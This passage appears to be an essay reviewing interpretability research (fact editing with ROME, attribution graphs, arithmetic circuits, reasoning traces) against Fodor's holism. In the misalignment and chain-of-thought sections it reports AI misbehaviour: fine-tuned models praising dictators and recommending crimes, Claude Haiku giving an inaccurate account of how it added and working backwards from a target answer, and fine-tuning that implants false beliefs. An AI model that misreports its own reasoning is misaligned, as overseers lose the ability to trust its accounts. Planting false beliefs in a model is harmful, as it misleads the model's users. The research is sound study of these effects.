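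They tested the models on 20 simple Python coding tasks. When the sparse model and an ordinary model predicted code equally well overall, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. One circuit uses two neurons and one attention head to determine whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. The first neuron detects the opening quotation mark, the second records which kind it is, and the head copies this record to the end of the text.

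Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model treat a nested list as if it were not nested. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an error nobody had looked for is better evidence for the explanation than a faithfulness score.

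The structure seems to extend to individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models have an identifiable role, a far larger share than in an ordinary model.

Making a model of fixed size sparser makes it worse at predicting text, and a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of comparable ability. The OpenAI team expects that sparse models will probably never match the best ordinary ones. The team also had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. So a network can do these small tasks with separable parts, but the networks people actually use are under strong pressure to share parts between tasks.

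### What interference does to the parts

Someone who thinks reasoning is holistic can still make a good case even if shared neurons prove nothing. Rotations and other linear maps can give every feature its own axis only when there are at least as many dimensions as features, and in superposition there are fewer. In the earlier pentagon example, silencing the direction that stores A reduces the readings of B and E by about 10% and those of C and D by 65%. No choice of axes lets an experimenter remove A and leave the other four intact.

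In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions overlap by about 0.016, which is small enough to ignore. But if 100 other features are active at full strength, their overlaps with a given feature's direction typically add up to about 0.16. This interference grows with the number of features a process uses at once, so Fodor's Quinean processes, which depend on the whole body of beliefs, would be the worst case.

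Shi and colleagues describe a result showing that, for certain families of simple logical tasks, a network needs more width to compute every task in the family than a layer needs to store the answers. Circuits that share neurons may therefore have to correct for each other's noise, and an account of one circuit would be incomplete without the others.

A partial reply is that features active most of the time got perpendicular directions in the toy model, so training might also keep whatever general reasoning uses constantly free of interference. Interference is also a matter of degree, like the heat that leaks between the rooms of Simon's building. Explanation by parts would still work well if only a few percent leaked between circuits, but not if as much leaked as in the pentagon.

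Nobody can yet say which is closer to the truth for reasoning in a large model. Saha and colleagues separated unrelated tasks in networks of 256 neurons, Bushnaq and colleagues took apart a model thousands of times smaller than today's leading ones, and OpenAI's circuits close quotation marks and brackets. The evidence from larger models mostly concerns addition, grammar and the meanings of single features. Even there, Delisle and Tan's dictionaries failed to capture up to a third of what lies outside the dominant direction. They measured how much this missing part matters for predicting ordinary text, but reasoning may depend on it more. The OpenAI team accepts that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

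## Stored facts and belief revision from 2022

Fodor claimed that thought is Quinean, or sensitive to the whole body of beliefs. Researchers can test this directly in a model by changing one fact it has learned and seeing what happens to the others. If the facts are connected as Quine thought beliefs are, it should be hard to change one alone, and a successful change should spread to whatever depends on it.

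### Finding a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching in which the corrupt run adds random noise to the vectors for the building's name, rather than changing a word in the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". The noise made "Seattle" much less likely. They then restored one internal vector, at one position and one layer, to its value from the clean run and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

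Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

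They tested this by rewriting facts. They treated the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory. Its input is a key, k, the pattern of neuron activity that identifies the subject. Its output, Wk, is a value that holds facts about the subject. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Find the key k* for "Space Needle" by averaging the neurons' activity at the end of the name over many short, random introductions.
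2. Search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output, while barely changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that it returns v* for k*:

new W = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Multiplying the new matrix by k* cancels the fraction and leaves v*. C summarises which directions the keys in ordinary text tend to use, so the edit acts more strongly along directions that keys for other subjects seldom use. The added term is a rank-one matrix, which is why the method is called rank-one model editing, or ROME.

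The formula also determines where the edit spreads. If C is left out and k* is (1, 0), a subject with the key (0, 1) is unaffected, while one with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change. The edit therefore carries over to subjects with similar keys, whether or not the new fact implies anything about them. If the Space Needle were in Paris, its lift attendants would work in Paris, but the edit doesn't change what the model has stored under their names.

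On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Researchers seemed able to find a single fact and replace it by making a small change to one matrix, which is hard to reconcile with the view that beliefs form a web.

Locating a fact in a network turned out to be a poor guide to where to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and edited each one at several layers. Many of the facts seemed to lie outside the layers that researchers usually edited, yet edits at those usual layers still worked. At layer 6, the correlation between the strength of the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

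Hase and colleagues' edits succeeded almost completely at every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to predict. But tracing predicted success hardly any better when they erased facts instead of replacing them, or when they scored the edits on paraphrases. Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A successful edit shows that a layer can control an answer, but not that the model stored the fact there.

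### Whether an edit spreads

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested what else changes when one fact in a language model is edited. One of their edits gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then identify Prince as Nicholas's brother, include Nicholas's profession among those of Prince's siblings, and name Nicholas as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince). It should give the same answers when asked about "Prince Roger Nelson", still list Tyka as his sister, and name the same mother as before.

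The team counted only edits that had worked and questions that depended on facts the model could already recall. Even so, the average accuracy of three weight-editing methods, including ROME, ranged from 38% to 66% across the models. The methods did well on aliases and badly on logical consequences. ROME's accuracy on logical consequences in GPT-J was 53.8% for edits to randomly chosen facts but 5.5% for edits to facts about popular subjects, which have more facts connected to them.

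The models usually did better when the researchers left the weights alone and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. The seven-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 29 points higher this way than with ROME. So the model could work out many of the consequences of a fact in its prompt, even though editing its weights didn't lead it to do so.

It is often unclear which consequences an edit should have. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that editing faces the old philosophical problem of how to revise beliefs rationally. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American or that both are Canadian. If it learns that the Moon is made of cheese, it might have to decide whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and lied about it. Quine held that any belief can be given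 up, but that central beliefs are harder to give up. Their consequences are also the hardest to list.

To get definite answers, the team built an artificial world in which facts about people are related. For example, where someone studied affects their likely occupation. The team trained a small transformer on 204 million tokens about this world and calculated what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe after each edit. The transformer always learned the edited fact, but when the edit should have changed the answer to a related question, it got that answer right only 1% of the time. After one edit changed a woman's university to one whose graduates were mostly politicians, the model still predicted that she was a Hollywood producer.

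This is a striking failure, but the model had only 83 million parameters and hadn't learned what "not" means even before the edits. Hase and colleagues list three possible causes that such a test can't distinguish: the editing method may be bad, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating the many people who wrote its training text and have no single set of beliefs to revise.

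Another reason not to count failed edits against Fodor is that his claim was about how a thinker responds to evidence, and an edit doesn't give the model any evidence. If a surgeon altered one of a patient's memories overnight, we wouldn't expect the patient to wake up having already revised every belief that depended on it.

### What the edits missed

Later work has examined why these edits fail. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes ROME's edits as "orphaned facts" that a model can recall but not reason with. It reports 61.5% accuracy on edited facts in GPT-2 XL, but 12.5% on questions that combine them with other facts. Editing both the place that stores the fact and the circuit that uses it cut this gap from 49 points to about 25. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* that an edit in a late layer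 can come too late for the next step of reasoning. Writing the edit redundantly raised accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 points, though it also disturbed more unrelated facts.

Shi (2026) gives the clearest diagnosis in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*. Suppose a model learns through further training, or fine-tuning, that Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan. It answers "Japan" when asked for her country, but when asked for the head of state of her country, it often names the head of state of her old one. Three fine-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters recalled at least 97% of the new facts but correctly answered only about 30% of these two-step questions.

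To answer, the model has to work out what "her country" refers to and then use the result. Shi found that the second step uses the vector at "her country" from the middle layers onwards. After fine-tuning, that vector was no closer to the model's usual vector for Japan than before. The training had taught the model to produce the word "Japan" only near the output, too late for the second step to use it.

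Shi then replaced that vector with the model's own vector for the new country and changed nothing else. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. Using the vector for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The mechanism for the second step therefore worked, but the edit had not reached it. A new training method that also adjusts this vector raised accuracy on the full test to 71%, without any two-step questions in the training data.

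So when an edit fails to spread, the cause may lie more in the edit than in the model. But Shi's results also give some evidence that the models' knowledge is less unified than Fodor's picture of thought requires. Before any editing, the same models correctly answered only about half of the two-step questions about facts from ordinary training when they couldn't write out their reasoning. Yet they correctly gave 86% to 91% of the second facts when asked for them alone.

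Part of this disunity has the same cause as the failed edits. Shi used the new method to retrain Qwen on facts it could already recall, so the retraining added no information. On questions where the model could already recall both facts, accuracy rose from 75% to 89%. But these questions have only one intermediate step, and they provide little evidence about whether a model weighs a new belief against everything else it has learned.

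### Beliefs that resist

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing that in *Believe It or Not*. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, including that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They compared a persuasive prompt, a newer method of editing weights, and fine-tuning on about 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the claim for granted.

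The edits to weights generalized poorly, but after training on documents, the model used the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and the claim affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The model usually kept this belief when a second model argued against it over several turns, whereas it often abandoned beliefs that came from the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar weakness even in models trained to accept facts from their prompts.

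The documents described supporting evidence and some of the consequences, so the training supplied part of the spread. The training's success also depended on how well the claim fitted what the model already knew, which is a more Quinean result. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Less absurd falsehoods lasted better. Quine would predict roughly this for beliefs near the centre of the web, although the model had also read far more text that contradicted the absurd claims.

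A global property like this might still leave a simple trace. In a smaller Llama model, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe to find a single direction that separates true statements from false ones, then tested it on topics it hadn't seen. It detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. The direction may partly reflect how well a claim fits the rest of the model's knowledge, which would resemble the running total that Fodor's argument seemed to rule out. It may also reflect quirks of the invented documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. The team suspects that this helped the probe.

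### Putting separate facts together

A model can also use something it learned in training to explain something new in its prompt. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of three made-up chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data included no examples of the chatbots' replies. The researchers then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German, and asked for its name.

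GPT-4o answered "Pangolin" more often with the German replies in the prompt than without them. The prompt contained neither the name nor the description, so the model had to connect the replies with a description from its training. This is a small case of the inference to the best explanation that Fodor thought no mechanism could perform feasibly. But GPT-4o mostly failed to name the other two chatbots, and it became less likely to answer "Axolotl" after seeing replies full of vowels. The successful case also required only one distant fact, so it is much better evidence for wide access than for sensitivity to the whole.

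### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a case where a change spread much further than intended. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model. The rate of such answers was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that the team had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

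This seems to fit holism, since one lesson altered answers on every subject. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether the change depends on a small part of the model's activity. He gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model identical replies under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. For each of four subjects, he kept the four directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation space that best captured the difference. The resulting subspaces overlapped heavily, even though he had taken them from the model before any harmful training.

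Nadaf then trained the model on harmful data while removing the subspace from its activations. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the subspace's activity to the original model, without any harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it didn't isolate what makes that behaviour generalise. Removing the subspace from the weights after training also failed. In this model, training on the insecure code didn't produce more misaligned answers than training on the security-course version, so the contrast that Betley's team found may depend on the model.

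Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for components instead of directions. They trained three copies of a smaller Qwen model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each pushed the original model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for every copy. They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

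| Harmful advice | No heads replaced | Top five replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, and much of the medical effect remained. Still, five heads accounted for most of the change in two of the three copies. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) finds a similar concentration using sparse autoencoders. In four models, 7% to 27% of features shifted, and a small fraction of features accounted for most of the total shift.

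A change can therefore have wide effects and still work through a small mechanism. If every price in a shop's spreadsheet depends on one cell for the exchange rate, changing that cell changes every price, and an accountant can explain why by pointing to the cell. Nadaf's subspace seems to work somewhat like that cell. It appears to record what kind of speaker the model is imitating, and the model appears to use that record whatever the subject.

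The spreadsheet is less holistic than Quine's web, though, because the prices don't affect whether the new exchange rate is accepted. The model that rejected the inverse cube law when asked to criticise it was closer to Quine's picture, since its existing knowledge affected whether it accepted the new claim. Researchers have traced emergent misalignment to a few heads or directions, but they haven't done the same for that kind of resistance.

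## Tracing a piece of reasoning from input to answer, 2023 to 2026

A model can store two facts correctly and still fail to combine them. To explain how it succeeds, researchers have to follow the intermediate steps from the prompt to the answer. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic published a method that maps these steps in an attribution graph, one prompt at a time.

### How an attribution graph works

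In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first build a more readable copy of the model, which they call a replacement model. They keep the attention heads and replace the MLPs with transcoder features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Their copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token.

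The copy makes many mistakes. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best copy predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, though the team had left out the prompts on which the original was most confident. The team therefore corrects the copy separately for each prompt, adding back the part of each MLP's output that the features missed and holding the attention patterns at their values in the original model. These corrections make the copy's output identical to the original's, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

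With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is easy to calculate:

edge = activity of the earlier feature × weight between the two features

A later feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for Texas has an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", which gives an edge of 3. A feature for capitals has an activity of 1 and a weight of 2, which gives an edge of 2. If the correction adds 1, the "Austin" feature receives 6 in total, and the graph can explain 5 of it.

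Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The team also manually groups features with similar roles, such as several that respond to Texas.

The graph describes the corrected copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or replace a group of features in the original and check whether the other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

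### Dallas, 36 + 59 and a rabbit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". When the team suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

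So the model takes the intermediate step, at least on this prompt. The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which suggests that a memorised association contributes to the answer.

For 36 + 59, Haiku uses two sets of paths at once. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91, so the account is incomplete.

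The researchers also asked Haiku how it got the answer. It described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is the method taught in schools rather than the one in the graph.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in some unexpected places, including a list of academic references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues substituted the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that one part of a circuit can serve inputs that look nothing alike. But they don't know how the model recognises that a reference calls for addition, or how it picks out the numbers to add, so the graph leaves Fodor's question about relevance open here.

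In the third case, Haiku had to write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its line was about hunger and ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had started the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The team then added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed the features.

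### What the graphs leave out

These examples are the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that draws such graphs for open-weight models, so other researchers can now try their own prompts.

For Fodor's question, the method's most serious gap is that it doesn't explain attention. It fixes the attention patterns, so it can show what a head copied from an earlier word but not why the head attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes "Sally" as the next word, but it omits the induction head's key step, which is matching the two "Aunts". When Haiku chose 1945 from three possible dates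 for the end of the Second World War, the graph also didn't show how it recognised the right date. Attention patterns largely determine which information the model treats as relevant, so the method leaves out much of what Fodor thought was hardest to explain.

Franco and colleagues trace the signals in the residual stream that make each attention head in a circuit attend to a particular token. Their method removes the most influential signals until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold. However, it doesn't explain how an MLP computes the signals it writes, so it leaves out much of what attribution graphs show.

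The other large gap is reconstruction error. Haiku's transcoder fails to reproduce 21.7% of what the MLPs compute, by Ameisen and colleagues' normalised measure. The error varies between prompts. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were uninterpretable corrections for this error, so the team couldn't trace the refusal back to the request.

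The graphs also predict an intervention's effects better in nearby layers than in distant ones. One layer after the intervention, the changes in the corrected copy and in the original model have a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies build up over later layers.

As with the pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues counted, the small size of the graphs is weak evidence against a dense mechanism, because both training and pruning favour few parts. The interventions are better evidence, because exchanging one group of features would be unlikely to change the answer neatly from "Austin" to "Sacramento" if most of the model's parts mattered to every answer.

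### Many narrow rules for arithmetic

An attribution graph explains one answer. To explain an ability, researchers also have to show that the same mechanism produces many answers. Arithmetic is a convenient test because researchers can try thousands of problems.

In 2023, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues traced how language models carry the numbers in a sum to the layers that produce the answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined what those layers do with the numbers. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, mainly the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. Their circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. In the middle and late layers, it needed only about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) for each operation.

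Most of these neurons follow narrow rules. On 226 − 68, for example, one neuron activates because the answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. A second neuron that raised the logits of answers ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178 as the best candidates, and a few more rules would single out 158. The team could match 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The other rules were usually still enough to produce the right answer.

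Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and deny that the models use a robust algorithm. By contrast, the small network that adds on a clock learned one compact method for all its sums. In Haiku, however, Ameisen and colleagues found that rules about the two numbers feed into rules about their sum, and they prefer to call it a graph of heuristics. The models that Nikankin and colleagues studied also process a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that processes each digit separately might learn something closer to the method taught in school.

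A mechanism made of many rules can still be a general circuit if the same rules cover new problems. Within a single operation they largely do, using about 3,200 neurons across 16 layers. But roughly 45% of each operation's important neurons are unique to it, so a circuit for all four operations would need between about 7,500 and 9,300 neurons. That is fewer than the 12,800 needed for four entirely separate circuits, but far more than the 3,200 needed for one common circuit.

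### Heads that apply an abstract rule

Some mechanisms are much less tied to particular inputs. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B prompts containing two three-token sequences with the same pattern, either ABA ("lamp river lamp") or ABB ("lamp river river"). The model had to complete a third sequence made of new tokens, and it got 95% right. Because the tokens were random, memorised associations between words could not help.

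The team found three groups of attention heads that do the work:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the last token of each example with the two before it and mark it as an A or a B.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use these marks to predict whether an A or a B should come next.
3. In late layers, "retrieval heads" find the token that plays this role in the unfinished sequence and copy it to the output.

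To test whether the marks were abstract, the researchers used pairs of prompts in which an example ended with the same token, but that token was an A in one prompt and a B in the other. Copying the output of the early heads from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the other rule's answer. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers instead removed low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to have the same effect.

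The symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that encode a task as a vector (the two scores have a correlation of 0.82), which Yin and Steinhardt found matter most for learning from examples. Most of them are not ordinary induction heads (a correlation of 0.13).

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that systematic thought needs parts that the mind can rearrange, and these marks look like such parts, since any token can fill either role. The marks aren't perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs also carry some information about the particular tokens. The task is also very easy for a reasoning task, since the only relation involved is whether two tokens are the same, and the prompt contains nothing irrelevant.

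In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on a similar task to see when such a mechanism develops. They swapped the internal mark for A with the mark for B and measured how often the network switched to the other rule's answer. The network never switched with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, switched 5% of the time with 100, and almost always switched with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate from 5% to 95%.

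In another experiment, Li and Webb tied each token to one role throughout training. The networks still answered almost every problem of the same kind correctly, but swapping the marks now had almost no effect. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network has learned a general mechanism. Training on varied data makes a general mechanism more likely, and training for much longer also did so in the networks with small vocabularies. Large language models learn from varied data, but the data is more varied for some skills than for others.

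The small transformers identified the rule with symbol abstraction heads like Llama's, but they applied it differently, by rotating the information in the residual stream. So even a general circuit for this task can differ between models.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, conclude from findings like these that compact circuits and shallow heuristics coexist in the same model. That seems right, and it means researchers have to determine separately for each ability whether the mechanism behind it is general.

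### When every prompt has its own circuit

Attribution graphs have made one version of Fodor's worry less plausible, since individual answers often depend on a limited number of parts of the network. They don't rule out a harder version, based on Fodor's view that what matters changes unpredictably from one question to the next. If the parts that matter change in the same way, each answer may have a small circuit while the ability has no general one. A researcher could then explain every past answer and still be unable to predict how the model will handle the next question. Better tools for tracing single prompts wouldn't solve this, because they would only produce more separate explanations.

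To see what to look for, suppose every prompt has a circuit of 100 parts. The table gives the total number of parts a researcher has to understand after tracing many prompts. In the first and last columns, the parts that aren't common to all prompts are new every time. In the middle column, those parts are picked at random for each prompt from a pool of 500.

| Prompts traced | 90 common, 10 always new | 90 common, 10 from a pool | 10 common, 90 always new |
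|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 190 | 181 | 910 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 524 | 9,010 |
| 1,000 | 10,090 | 590 | 90,010 |

The parts that circuits have in common explain most of every answer when the circuits share 90% of their parts, but very little when they share 10%. Even at 90%, the total number of distinct parts keeps growing if the remaining parts of each circuit are always new. A total that levels off is therefore stronger evidence for a general circuit than a high overlap between two circuits.

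Some growth is harmless, since different cities should need different features. The graphs for Dallas and Oakland have different features for the cities, states and answers, but both use features for naming a capital, and Lindsey and colleagues could swap the Texas features for the California ones. Growth matters in the parts that operate on this content, such as the features for naming a capital. Even these parts may suit some content better than others. When the team inserted features for places that weren't American states into the Dallas prompt, they sometimes had to strengthen those features to change the answer.

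The measured overlap also depends heavily on the method. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the groups shared between languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The overlap is therefore 74% if one counts all active features, or 37% if one counts only those that influence the answer enough to survive pruning.

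The transcoder can make circuits look more different than they are. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. The model may have no general way to produce "during", but the cause could also be feature splitting, in which case larger transcoders would keep adding features even if the model's mechanism stayed the same.

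Franco and colleagues avoid this problem by working on the original model without a transcoder. On the task with Mary and John, the circuits they find in GPT-2 small average 85 nodes and 154 edges and differ mainly by the order of the names. The circuits in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, fall into many smaller groups according to the wording, such as whether the sentence begins with "While" or "Then". Pythia-160M is thus closer to having no general circuit for the task, although a person would regard the task as the same every time.

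They also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese for a multilingual model. The circuits largely reused the same components, but the signals between them often differed by language. The differences tended to be larger for less closely related languages, although four languages give only six pairs to compare. As more circuits are traced, a count of components would level off sooner than a count of signals. Both counts could be right, since a shared head can perform the same operation on different signals, as the filter heads in Llama do.

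All these counts come from narrow tasks, where circuits should overlap most. They show that circuits can fall into a few groups rather than each prompt having its own mechanism, but they don't establish where the number of distinct circuits would level off for open-ended reasoning.

### Reasoning written out over thousands of tokens

Leading models now solve hard problems by writing a long chain of thought before they answer. A model produces each token in a separate pass and reads it in every later pass, but an attribution graph covers only one pass. A researcher could draw a graph for every token and still not know which of the thousands of steps led the model to its answer.

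Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore used sentences as their units of analysis. They studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, on ten mathematics problems that it solves between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they chose one correct and one incorrect solution, and these solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

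To measure a sentence's importance, the researchers had the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept only the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original. The more the final answers differed between the two sets, the more important they considered the sentence.

One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first assumes four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Suppose the model writes "Wait, I should check the first digit" and, a few sentences later, "so the total is 19". If researchers stop the model after each sentence and ask for an answer, the answer changes at the calculation, so the calculation seems to matter most. But once the model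 has decided to check, it would probably reach the calculation anyway, so the new measure assigns more importance to the decision.

By this measure, sentences that made plans, expressed doubt or backtracked mattered more than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. Certain attention heads, called "receiver heads", also focus on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks, and removing these heads lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. Any earlier sentence can affect a later one, but a few have much more influence than the rest.

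However, the measures agree only modestly. The correlation between a sentence's effect on later sentences and the attention it received from these heads averaged 0.22. The main results also rest on just 20 solutions by one model, all in mathematics, though the team applied its methods to other reasoning models. A map of sentences can't replace circuits, because it shows that a decision to check mattered but not what inside the model produced that decision. A model's text can also mislead, as Haiku's account of its addition did. In another case, Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku had started from a target answer and worked backwards to an intermediate value that would lead to it.

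Intermediate steps don't always contribute to the answer. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) studied models that reason in "latent" steps, feeding a vector back into themselves instead of writing a word. The task was to follow chains of made-up statements, such as "Every dax is a wug", to a conclusion. Four language models that had learned latent reasoning through fine-tuning lost at most one percentage point of accuracy when the researchers removed the latent steps. The models had learned to find the answer in a single pass. By contrast, in a fine-tuned GPT-2 that wrote out its steps, the internal activity moved from one link of the chain to the next and reached the answer only at the end.

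That result depends on training. A two-layer model that learned a simpler version of the task from scratch scored 94.5% with its latent steps and 13.8% without them. So researchers have to test whether a model's latent steps matter before they can tell whether a single-pass circuit would be enough.

### What reasoning training adds

Reasoning models usually start as base models, which companies then train to produce long chains of thought. If this training only teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, circuits found in the base model should help explain the reasoning model too.

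*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), by Constantin Venhoff and colleagues, tests this idea with a hybrid. The base model writes the text, while the reasoning model's internal features determine when to push the base model towards a certain kind of step. Each push adds a vector to the base model's activations about 37% of the way through its layers. The more of the gap between the two models the hybrid closes, the less the reasoning model must have learned beyond timing. The researchers conclude that the base model already has the reasoning skills and that the reasoning model learns when to use them. However, they optimised the vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next tokens, so the vectors may add some skill as well as switching on existing skills.

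Backtracking fits the idea less well. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) extracts a direction for backtracking from a base model's activations. Adding it to the reasoning model made that model turn back and reconsider, about as effectively as a direction taken from the reasoning model. Neither direction had this effect in the base model. Finetuning therefore seems to have changed how later parts of the model respond to a representation the base model already had, and a circuit from the base model would not include that change.

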